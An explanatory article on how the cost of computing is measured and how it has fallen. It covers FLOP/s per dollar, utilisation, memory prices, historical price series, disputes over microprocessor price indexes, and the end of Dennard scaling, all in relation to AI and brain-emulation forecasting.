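# The Price of Computing: Trends and Forecasts for AI and Whole-Brain Emulation

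## What it means to put a price on computation

The price of computation is the money it takes to do a given amount of arithmetic on a machine. It has fallen by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since 1940. The best-known regularity in that history is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many writers also use the name loosely for any steady exponential gain in computing. This can mislead because a transistor count doesn't measure price, and a chip with twice the transistors may cost twice as much.

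AI forecasters follow computing prices because computing power has been a main source of progress in AI. Our World in Data attributes much of the recent improvement to scaling up existing systems, with bigger models, more data and more computation. When the price of computation falls, a laboratory can scale further on the same budget.

A smaller group of forecasters is interested in whole-brain emulation, the simulation of an individual brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Engineers would build the emulation from a scan of the brain and run it on a computer. Anyone with an estimate of the speed and memory the computer would need can use a price trend to find the year in which a given budget would cover them. This calculation doesn't establish whether the scan and the software would be ready by then.

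### Counting arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation, which stores a number as a sign, some digits and an exponent. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a rate. Training an AI model takes some number of FLOP, and a chip performs them at some number of FLOP/s. Older sources write FLOPS for the rate, which is easy to confuse with FLOPs, the plural of the count. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), written for specialists at the chip designer NVIDIA, distinguishes the two in a footnote. Modern chip speeds are measured in teraFLOP/s, or trillions (10¹²) of operations per second.

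Most trend studies track price-performance, which is a chip's FLOP/s divided by its purchase price in dollars. Both quantities depend on choices, the first of which is the number format, or how many bits store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, and the smallest format, FP4, uses four. Fewer bits give less precision, but a chip can move and process more of the shorter numbers at once. In an eight-bit format, one bit holds the sign, which leaves only seven to divide between the exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and the digits, which set the precision. NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI data centres, with two such formats, one with four exponent bits and three digit bits and the other with five and two. Moving from FP16 to FP8 halves the storage and doubles the speed.

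NVIDIA's specification sheet lists the H100 at 67 teraFLOP/s for FP32, 1,979 for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8. The FP16 and FP8 figures need to be halved because they assume "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip zeros in networks where two of every four values are zero. The technical note *peak FLOPS* points out that the GPU does no additional arithmetic in this mode; NVIDIA counts the skipped operations. The "dense" speed, without sparsity, can be calculated from the chip's design. An H100 has 528 matrix-multiplying units, each of which completes 1,024 FP16 operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives about 989 teraFLOP/s.

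The results of a trend study therefore depend on how it treats number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 throughout, which keeps old and new chips comparable but leaves out the gains from the shorter formats that AI work now uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, instead multiplies peak speed by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second on this measure at both FP16 and FP8, so a chip's score does not rise merely because it uses numbers half as long. The two methods can produce different growth rates for the same chips.

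### Peak speed and achieved speed

A chip almost never runs at its peak, because processors wait for data and for each other, and power and temperature limits slow the clock. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. For training, engineers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of tokens (word fragments) processed per second by the FLOP each token requires, then dividing by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard approximation of about six FLOP per token for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The forward pass through the network uses two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which calculates the corrections, uses about four. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 48 billion FLOP per token, ignoring a smaller term for the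 attention mechanism. At 40% utilisation, an H100 would train it on about 8,200 tokens per second.

A figure of 40% describes a well-tuned run, and plenty of competent teams get half of that. The same guide recommends aiming above 40% in training and lists 46% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Pedersen and colleagues give 35–50% as the healthy range, but their own review of large internal NVIDIA clusters found a training average of about 20% over two weeks. Other recent reports give similarly low figures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips and 18% once restarts are counted. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which covers training small Turkish legal models on H100s, gives medians of 19–21%.

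Published utilisation figures can also be unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job with a reported utilisation of 54% when the hardware's counters showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. Utilisation figures also depend on which peak is used. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the throughput of 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilisation can exceed 100%. That ratio is a usable measure of training speed, but it gives the wrong result in a formula that uses an FP4 peak.

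### Memory as a separate good

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic speed. A chip also needs memory capacity (in gigabytes) to store numbers and memory bandwidth (in bytes per second) to move them to the arithmetic units. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. It can perform 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, so it must perform about 295 operations on each byte it fetches (989 trillion / 3.35 trillion) to keep its arithmetic units busy.

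Training usually offers that much work per byte, but generating text often does not. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. At FP16, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, or one operation per byte. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that the chip performs more operations each time it reads a parameter. Even so, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, still treat memory as the primary bottleneck of text generation.

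The prices of arithmetic and memory have also diverged. According to Ma and Patterson, NVIDIA's 64-bit speed rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked next to the processor. Its price rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell between 2022 and 2025, by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. All memory prices then surged in 2026, though HBM lagged because makers sell it on yearly contracts (DRAMeXchange, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026). The market-research firm TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, 2026). At those prices, 80 gigabytes would cost about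 $1,070 in 2026 and $2,370 in 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share of the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13–14%. NVIDIA's H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running trained models, as the think tank IFP notes. FLOP/s per dollar does not measure that improvement.

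### Four prices for the same chip

The purchase price is what a buyer pays for the chip on its card or module. Most AI chips have no single list price, so Epoch AI estimates prices from reported transactions, order values and executives' statements. Its estimates for an H100 are $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use, it uses the procurement cost. This excludes the margin an outside customer would pay, so those chips look cheaper.

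The cost of a full system includes the chip, the rest of the server, the network, the building and the power supply. The ratio of this cost to the chip's price varies a good deal. *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI timelines, lists a complete rack server at $30,000, which is 36% more than the $22,000 price of its four processors. Electricity is an additional running cost. An H100 drawing its full 700 watts for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours. At the five cents per kilowatt-hour that AI Impacts assumed, that costs about $1,200, or 5% of the chip's price, excluding cooling.

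The rental price is what a customer pays for one hour of one chip. It has to cover the system, the electricity, the staff and the owner's profit. It also rises when chips are scarce, so it can go up even as new chips get better. The purchase price alone of a $26,000 chip, spread over every hour of four years, is about 74 cents an hour.

The cost per FLOP over the chip's life is the price of the arithmetic itself:

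**cost per FLOP = purchase price ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of service)**

Take the H100 at $26,000, with a dense FP16 peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and four years of service, or about 126 million seconds. The denominator is 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸, which is about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Each FLOP then costs about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars. Turned over, one dollar buys roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, counting the chip alone. The calculation assumes that the chip always has a job to run, and it ignores interest and resale value. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

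| Assumption | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Base case (FP16, 40%, four years, chip only) | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| FP8 instead of FP16 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| FP32 instead of FP16 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20% utilisation | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Three years of service | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Six years of service | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 36% extra for the rest of the server | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The effects of these assumptions multiply. A dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at FP16, with 20% utilisation, three years of service and the price of the more expensive server. It buys nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ at FP8, with 40% utilisation, six years of service and the price of the chip alone. The results differ elevenfold for the same chip at the same purchase price, and comparing two studies without matching their assumptions can easily introduce a gap this large.

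Mixing the four prices produces even larger gaps. AI Impacts put the 2017 price of one gigaFLOP/s (10⁹ FLOP/s) at $0.03–0.30 for GPUs and at $158 for a server rented from Amazon. The GPU figure is a chip's price divided by its theoretical peak speed. The Amazon figure is about three years' rent on a machine without GPUs, divided by a speed that a user measured. AI Impacts doubted that the costs left out of the hardware price could explain a factor of a hundred or more.

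### Growth rates and the value of a dollar

Comparing prices across years requires a dollar of constant value. Researchers usually convert past prices with the consumer price index, which tracks a basket of household goods. The index captures opportunity cost, meaning what else the same money could have bought. As Our World in Data acknowledges, it does not measure the prices of AI goods. The adjustment is small over a few years but far larger over eighty. Epoch AI's series for AI chips since 2023, for example, grows by 45% a year in nominal (unadjusted) dollars and by 49% in constant 2025 dollars. The adjusted rate is higher because $30,000 in 2023 was worth more than $30,000 in 2025, so the correction raises the price of the older chips.

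Growth by a constant percentage is exponential. On an ordinary chart, it looks flat for decades and then shoots upward, which hides nearly all the useful detail. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage then appears as a straight line, and a bend means the rate has changed.

Authors express the slope of that line in different ways. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Its decade time, the time it takes to grow tenfold, is ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + g), or 3.32 doubling times. ("Decade" here means a factor of ten and has nothing to do with ten years.)

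| Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Decade time (years) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 24.2 | 2.6-fold |
| 26% | 3.0 | 10.0 | 10-fold |
| 41% (Moore's law) | 2.0 | 6.6 | 32-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 54-fold |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1,024-fold |

Decade times are useful for forecasts because today's price is often several factors of ten above an affordable one. Suppose a computer able to run some program costs a thousand times more than anyone will pay. Closing that gap takes three decade times, about 17 years if price-performance grows by 49% a year and 30 years if it grows by 26%. If the estimate of how much computing the program needs is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by one decade time, about six years in the faster case and ten in the slower.

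## The record from mechanical calculators to the 2010s

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) contains the longest price series for computing, which starts with clerks doing sums by hand. It compiles costs and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. The paper's unit of computing power is one person with pencil and paper, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

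No single test suits both a clerk and a PC, so Nordhaus linked several. Machines from before about 1944 are compared by how fast they add. For early electronic computers he used formulas that combine speed with memory, and for later ones he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a standard set of programs. One of the formulas comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*:

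**computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]**

The top line is an estimate of how much information the machine handles in one operation (a "word" is the number of bits it processes at once). The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the clerk, that average is about 16 seconds.

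An index that chains different tests together can drift away from what it first measured. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell PC. Moravec's formula put the machine at 470 billion times manual computing and the chained index put it at 410 billion, a difference of 15%, which is small over eleven orders of magnitude.

Nordhaus's cost measure includes operating costs as well as interest and depreciation on the machine, each at 10% a year. It assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. In 2006 dollars, a million computations cost about $458 by hand and $92 on the median device of 1900–1939. By 2000–2006 the median cost had fallen to about $1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

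Almost all of that fall came after 1940. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk with its adding machine worked six times as fast as one without. As late as 1946, a champion abacus operator in Tokyo beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests. In Nordhaus's regression, cost fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no progress. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940.

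In the regression, the best-fitting year for the break in the trend is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. The table shows ordinary annual growth in computing per dollar, converted from the logarithmic rates Nordhaus reports.

| Period | Annual growth | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | about 1% or less | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 5.4 |
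| 1965–1975 | 44% | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 3.8 |

The average decade time since 1945 was about five years, but the pace varied. Progress slowed in the middle of the period, and Nordhaus could not explain why. Some of the variation may also come from the benchmarks. When he compared two commercial tests on the same 30 PCs over the same 11 months, one showed performance per dollar improving by 24% a year and the other by 38%. He asked the publishers about the difference, but they did not explain it.

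### Moravec, Kurzweil, and Koh and Magee

Several other data series cover the same period, and they agree partly because they share data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces the overlaps. A 2001 version of Nordhaus's study took much of its data from Moravec, as did a series by Koh and Magee that Muehlhauser and Rieber later extended to 2014. In both the 2001 study and the extended series, the price of computing fell tenfold about every five years after 1940. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would provide.

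The extended series measures millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar, which rose by 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years. After 2000, it rose tenfold about every four years. Before the 1940s, the series shows slow progress, roughly tenfold in 20 years, whereas Nordhaus found none.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the growth rate itself keeps rising, from a doubling every three years in the first half of the twentieth century to every two years in the 1950s and 1960s and every year by the end of the century. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes 10, 6.6 and 3.3 years respectively. Nordhaus's figures match the last rate fairly well but not the first, and the slowdown between 1965 and 1985 is hard to reconcile with steady acceleration.

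The measured rate of improvement also depends on the unit. The 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, which used a separate collection of processor prices, found that performance per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years in MIPS and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s. A list on Wikipedia gives about four years for FLOP/s, but it had only two entries from before 1990, and AI Impacts could not substantiate the list's 2015 figure. The evidence for the long-run FLOP/s trend therefore comes mostly from one dataset.

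### Separating price from quality

Government statisticians face a version of the same problem when they measure the price change of a product that keeps getting better. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*, use the example of a table whose maker switches from maple to oak. If the price rises by $60 and the oak is worth $40 more, the pure price increase is $20. Improvements to microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run a computer's programs, have no such obvious price.

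One solution is a matched-model index, which averages the price changes of individual models that are on sale in two successive periods. Since each model is the same product in both periods, there is no quality change to remove. The method works if sellers cut the price of old chips when better ones arrive. But if an old chip still sells for $300 when one twice as fast appears at the same price, the index doesn't change, even though $300 now buys twice the speed.

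A hedonic index compares different models with each other. The statistician pools the chips on sale over two years and fits an equation such as:

**ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)**

Here b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d is the change in log price at fixed performance. If d is −1.027, for example, the price of the same performance has fallen by 64%, because e^−1.027 is about 0.36. The statistician can replace the performance score with technical features such as clock speed and memory size, or use both, and this choice became the main subject of a long dispute.

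### The dispute over microprocessor prices

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the US Producer Price Index (PPI), which tracks the prices that producers receive. Its microprocessor series fell by nearly half each year in the early 2000s, but by only a few percent a year after 2010. Taken literally, this meant that microprocessors, a major source of cheaper computing, had almost stopped falling in price.

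*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argued that the slowdown was largely a measurement error. Within a year of launch, Intel, the dominant maker, cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 20% of those it introduced in 2010–2012. When list prices rarely change, a matched-model index shows almost no price change, however good the new chips are.

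They instead built a hedonic index from SPEC benchmark scores and prices from each chip's first year only. They distrusted later list prices because Intel may have been giving unlisted discounts on older chips, or the lists may have been accurate but hardly anyone was still buying at those prices. The table shows the average annual price fall on three measures.

| Period | Official PPI | Hedonic, SPEC scores | Hedonic, technical features |
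|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 48% | 42% | 41% |
| 2004–2009 | 26% | 46% | 18% |
| 2009–2013 | 6% | 42% | 14% |

The last two columns use the same early prices and differ only after 2004. Clock speeds stopped rising around then because the chips were getting too hot, and Intel began to put several processing cores on each chip. Byrne and colleagues found that their index based on technical features implied no improvement in chip quality between 2010 and 2013, while SPEC scores kept rising. They concluded that the features were a poor proxy for what buyers got.

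Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reached the opposite conclusion using a longer list of features, including chip architecture, memory bandwidth and power use. His hedonic index of Intel's list prices fell by 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, 35% a year from 2006 to 2009 and 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. The last figure is slightly below the official one. Internet retail prices, which he had up to 2010, also fell more slowly after 2004.

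Flamm's main objection to the SPEC-based index is that it omits relevant variables. A chip's features affect its production cost as well as its speed, so an equation that includes only performance can attribute price changes to the passage of time when changes in features caused them. Flamm demonstrated this with a simulated chip market in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10. He estimated a fall of $10 with an equation that included all the relevant features, but $75 with one that included only speed. This proves that the bias is possible, but it doesn't measure the bias in the real Intel data, because Flamm chose the simulation's costs himself.

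Other evidence also points to a slowdown. Flamm found that Intel desktop chips improved by 58–64% a year on the main SPEC tests in the late 1990s, 33–34% in 2000–2004 and only 17–25% from 2005 to 2016. The Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, fell by 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years. If processors really were getting so much cheaper, computers should have become much cheaper too. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes Byrne and his co-authors acknowledging that puzzle. They suspected that the official computer indexes might also have measurement problems.

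Neither side had the prices that large computer makers actually paid, which would have settled the matter. Retail prices don't help much, since a small buyer may pay the list price while a large one gets a rebate. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel's rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion over 2003–2007.

A tenfold price fall takes about four years at 42% a year, 37 years at 6%, and about 65 years at 3.5%. A forecaster of computing costs shouldn't use any of these rates, because a hedonic index doesn't measure performance per dollar. In the SPEC-based equations, b is about 2.6 after 2007, so a chip with twice the performance sells for about six times as much. In the index, speed in a single chip therefore carries a premium, which someone who can spread the work over many chips has no reason to pay.

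Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year over 2000–2013, while their measure of performance rose by 29% a year after 2004. Together these figures imply that performance per dollar grew by roughly 45% a year (1.29 ÷ 0.89). Using Flamm's lower figures for performance, growth was 31–40%. At these rates, performance per dollar grew tenfold roughly every six to eight and a half years, which is slower than in the 1990s but still substantial.

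The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since moved toward hedonic methods. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) notes that microprocessor prices now change mainly when one product replaces another, so the measured price change depends heavily on the quality adjustment. The Bureau's model for desktop chips combines a performance benchmark with selected technical features.

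### The slowdown that AI Impacts reported

AI Impacts (2017) found that the price of single-precision (FP32) computing on the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the preceding quarter-century. Anyone who had used the old rate to predict when hardware for AI would become cheap would have to predict a much later date.

The estimate came from two sources. The first was a set of launch prices and theoretical peak speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, for NVIDIA and AMD graphics processors and Intel's Xeon Phi chips. In this data, performance per dollar grew at a rate between about threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten. The second was a list of the best-value GPUs from the benchmark company Passmark, which AI Impacts recovered from archived copies of Passmark's web page. To avoid outliers, the researchers tracked the 95th percentile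 of the top 50 instead of the single best-value card. Performance per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in about 12.

The researchers acknowledged problems with their data. Many machines had no release price, and different versions of one benchmark disagreed by a factor of five. They kept getting unbelievable results and looking for the errors responsible, and they warned that this "process is likely to leave remaining errors", biased toward results they found believable. Grace (2017), announcing the finding, added that the new prices were mostly far lower than the old trends predicted, which suggests either a bad conversion between measures or a burst of fast progress that nobody had recorded. She called the slowdown tentative.

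The contrast between four years and twelve is also open to doubt, because the four-year figure comes mainly from general-purpose processors and older measures, while the twelve-year figure comes from GPUs. AI Impacts saw no sign of slowing within the GPU data, which cover roughly 2011 to 2017. Those data are better evidence of modest growth in those years than of a sudden drop from a higher rate.

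Larger GPU datasets published since 2022 show faster growth, and Epoch AI's series for AI chips since 2023 shows growth at a rate of tenfold every 5.8 years. Because the Epoch series covers different chips in different years and includes gains from shorter number formats, it is evidence against using the 2017 figure for AI hardware, but not evidence that the figure was wrong for FP32 at the time.

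The price of computing has fallen so much since 1945 that none of these disputes casts doubt on the long-run exponential decline. The rate over any particular decade is less certain. By Nordhaus's figures, someone in 1985 who extrapolated from the previous decade would have expected computing per dollar to grow about ninefold by 1995, but it grew about 1,700-fold.

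## Why chips became cheaper and what changed when transistor scaling slowed

For about four decades from the mid-1960s, computing became cheaper mainly because transistors became smaller. A manufacturer prints circuits on a round silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into chips. The cost of processing a wafer depends only loosely on how many transistors it holds, so packing in more of them makes each one cheaper. Flamm expresses this as an identity:

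**cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × area per transistor**

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, chipmakers introduced a new manufacturing generation, or "node", about every three years. Each node shortened the smallest printable feature by 30%, which roughly halved its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If the cost per area stayed constant, the cost per transistor would halve every three years, or fall by 21% a year. In the mid-1990s, chipmakers moved to a two-year cycle, which raised the expected fall to almost 30% a year.

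The cost per area stayed nearly constant only because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, which offset the extra processing that each node required. The last such move, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. Intel expected to use 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm node but launched that node in 2012 without them. Intel's density gains were also smaller than the ideal, mainly because the wiring in processors became more complex. Between the 130 nm and 22 nm nodes, average area per transistor shrank by 38% per node. At that rate, the cost per transistor falls only if the cost per area rises by less than 61% per node (1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.61). Intel's two-year cycle ended with the 14 nm node in 2014, and the next node took about four years.

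### Dennard scaling and its end

Shrinking a transistor also used to make it faster without making the chip hotter. This regularity takes its name from Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who invented DRAM. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly:

**power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed**

If every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its old size and the designer lowers the voltage in proportion, capacitance (the charge needed per volt) also falls to 0.7. The transistor can switch 1.43 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). Its power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of the old value. Its area also falls to 0.49. Power per square millimetre therefore stays the same, while a chip of the same size has about twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster.

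The supply voltage stopped falling in the mid-2000s because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but some current still flows below that threshold. At room temperature, this current falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts therefore makes a switched-off transistor leak about ten times as much. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slow. Holt (2016), who then ran manufacturing at Intel, wrote in *Moore's Law* that performance starts to suffer significantly at about 0.5 volts.

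Leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to roughly 10% at 100 nm, according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Manufacturers later cut leakage by orders of magnitude with the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so the gate can control it from several sides. But the 60-millivolt rule still applies to FinFETs, and supply voltages remain around 0.7 volts.

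If the voltage is fixed, shrinking transistor dimensions by 30% and raising the clock speed by the usual amount doubles the power per square millimetre. Even at a constant clock speed, power density rises by 43%. Designers therefore mostly stopped raising clock speeds. An H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, while Intel's fastest desktop chips had already passed 3 gigahertz by 2003.

### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor today

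TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's AI chips, sells wafers by node, or manufacturing generation. Node names such as "3nm" no longer describe a physical dimension. For example, the transistor gates on a 3nm chip are about 48 nm apart. Wafer prices are confidential, so the public figures are analysts' estimates and press reports. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer* gives estimated average prices of $13,495 for a 5nm wafer in 2020 and $19,865 for a later 3nm wafer. TechNode (2025) reported about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer and $25,000–27,000 for a 3nm wafer.

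Whether transistors are still getting cheaper depends on which 3nm price is used. Live in the Future, a little-known website that compiled prices and densities for ten nodes, used $20,000. It found that the cost per transistor rose by 22% at 2nm, because the wafer price rose by 50% and density by only 23%. With TechNode's 3nm prices, the same calculation shows that the cost per transistor fell by 2–10%.

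Estimates for earlier nodes also conflict. In the website's figures, the cost per transistor fell by about 18% a year between 2004 and 2011 and 9% a year between 2011 and 2022. But Google's Milind Shah told a 2023 engineering conference that the cost had stayed flat since the 28 nm node, which entered production around 2011. The account of his talk comes from Or-Bach, who had predicted the stall in 2014 and heads a company that promotes an alternative way of building chips. Cadence reported that ARM's Greg Yeric had objected in an earlier keynote that all the graphs of rising transistor costs came from one report by the consultancy IBS, which modelled the costs. Intel showed its own costs still falling at 14 nm, but published them only as an index, without dollar amounts.

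Published densities also overstate how tightly transistors are packed in real chips on the newest nodes. The H100, which TSMC makes on a version of its 5nm process, has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, whereas the website lists 171 million for 5nm. The old decline of 20–30% a year has probably slowed to between zero and 10%.

Wafer prices can also rise without any change in technology. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*, attributes the manufacturers' stronger bargaining position to demand for AI chips. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported that TSMC could not meet demand even with 160,000–175,000 3nm wafers a month. By November, Taiwanese chip designers were being notified of further increases for early 2027, which TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) put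 at up to 20%. A price increase on an existing node raises the buyer's cost per transistor by the same percentage, because transistor density stays the same.

For an AI chip, though, the wafer is a small part of the price. The H100's die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) measures 814 square millimetres, so roughly 60 fit on a 300 mm wafer. At $13,495 a wafer, each die costs about $225 before allowing for defects, while the finished product sells for around $26,000. Doubling the wafer price would add a few hundred dollars. Memory, packaging and NVIDIA's profit margin make up much more of the price.

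### What designers did instead

Once clock speeds levelled off, designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. If 5% of a program's work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than 20 times faster. AI suits parallel hardware because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which divides into many independent sums. The H100 has 16,896 cores for FP32 arithmetic. Each extra core takes up silicon and uses power, so adding more makes computing cheaper only if transistors become cheaper and more efficient.

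**Matrix units** do more arithmetic with the same amount of silicon. An ordinary GPU core completes one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. NVIDIA's first tensor core, introduced in 2017, completed 64 of each per tick by multiplying two four-by-four matrices and adding a third. One set of control circuits directs all these operations. Tensor cores now have peak speeds 15 to 30 times the FP32 rate of ordinary cores, according to *Omokage* (2026), a study of how AI agents write GPU programs. The main drawback is lost flexibility, since the circuits do little except multiply matrices.

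Much of the gain from specialisation has already happened. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of FP16 operations it performs per clock cycle and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. They estimated that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. If a third of the chip's transistors are used for FP16 work, the chip uses about ten times as many per operation as the bare multiplier. Further specialisation could therefore bring at most about another tenfold gain, and probably less, because a usable chip also needs caches, control circuits and connections to memory.

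**Shorter number formats** reduce circuitry and memory traffic. Halving the length of the numbers cuts the transistors needed for a simple multiplier by about a factor of four. Peak speed usually only doubles, although on NVIDIA's B300 it rises by a factor of 3.1 from FP8 to FP4. The extra hardware is cheap, and the main drawbacks for users are lower accuracy and the work of converting their models. Some users can recover the accuracy with programs, described in *Omokage*, that split each FP32 number into shorter pieces, process the pieces on tensor cores and combine the results.

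But precision can be halved only twice more after FP4, from four bits to two and then to one. Four bits can represent 16 different values, two bits four, and one bit two. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) note in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* that IBM's NorthPole chip already supports 2-bit arithmetic. However, NorthPole only runs trained models, and training a model at low precision is harder than running one.

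**Larger dies** add speed roughly in proportion to their area, up to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which the H100 nearly reaches. Cost rises faster than area because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of perfect dies is e^(−defect density × area). With one defect per ten square centimetres, 44% of H100-sized dies would be perfect, compared with 67% of dies half that size. NVIDIA can still use many imperfect dies because it builds in spare cores and switches off defective cores. The full H100 design has 18,432 FP32 cores, and the most common version ships with 8% of them disabled.

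NVIDIA's 2024 Blackwell generation exceeded the printing limit by joining two large dies that software can treat as one processor. This roughly doubles both the processor's speed and the silicon it uses, so by itself it does little to improve performance per dollar. Designers can join four or more dies, but heat becomes a problem. The power rating of NVIDIA's top data-centre GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) models the fastest speed a program can reach under a chip's power cap, and traffic between the two dies counts towards that cap.

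**Advanced packaging** makes these combinations possible. It places several dies on a base with much finer wiring than a circuit board has, so data travel a shorter distance. Ho and colleagues collected estimates that sending one bit off a chip takes 1–10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 0.6 picojoules to send it across the chip. In 2016, Holt considered the usual silicon base too expensive for broad use. Intel developed a cheaper version that places a small silicon bridge only where two dies meet. Packaging can keep improving, but each product's cost still includes every die it contains.

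### The memory wall

Chipmakers responded to slow memory mainly by adopting high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA's first GPU with HBM, the P100, reached a memory bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second in 2016, more than twice that of the best data-centre GPU of the previous generation. It initially held only 16 gigabytes, half as much as the older card with the most memory. Manufacturers can add more and faster stacks of HBM, but memory is already the largest component cost of an AI chip.

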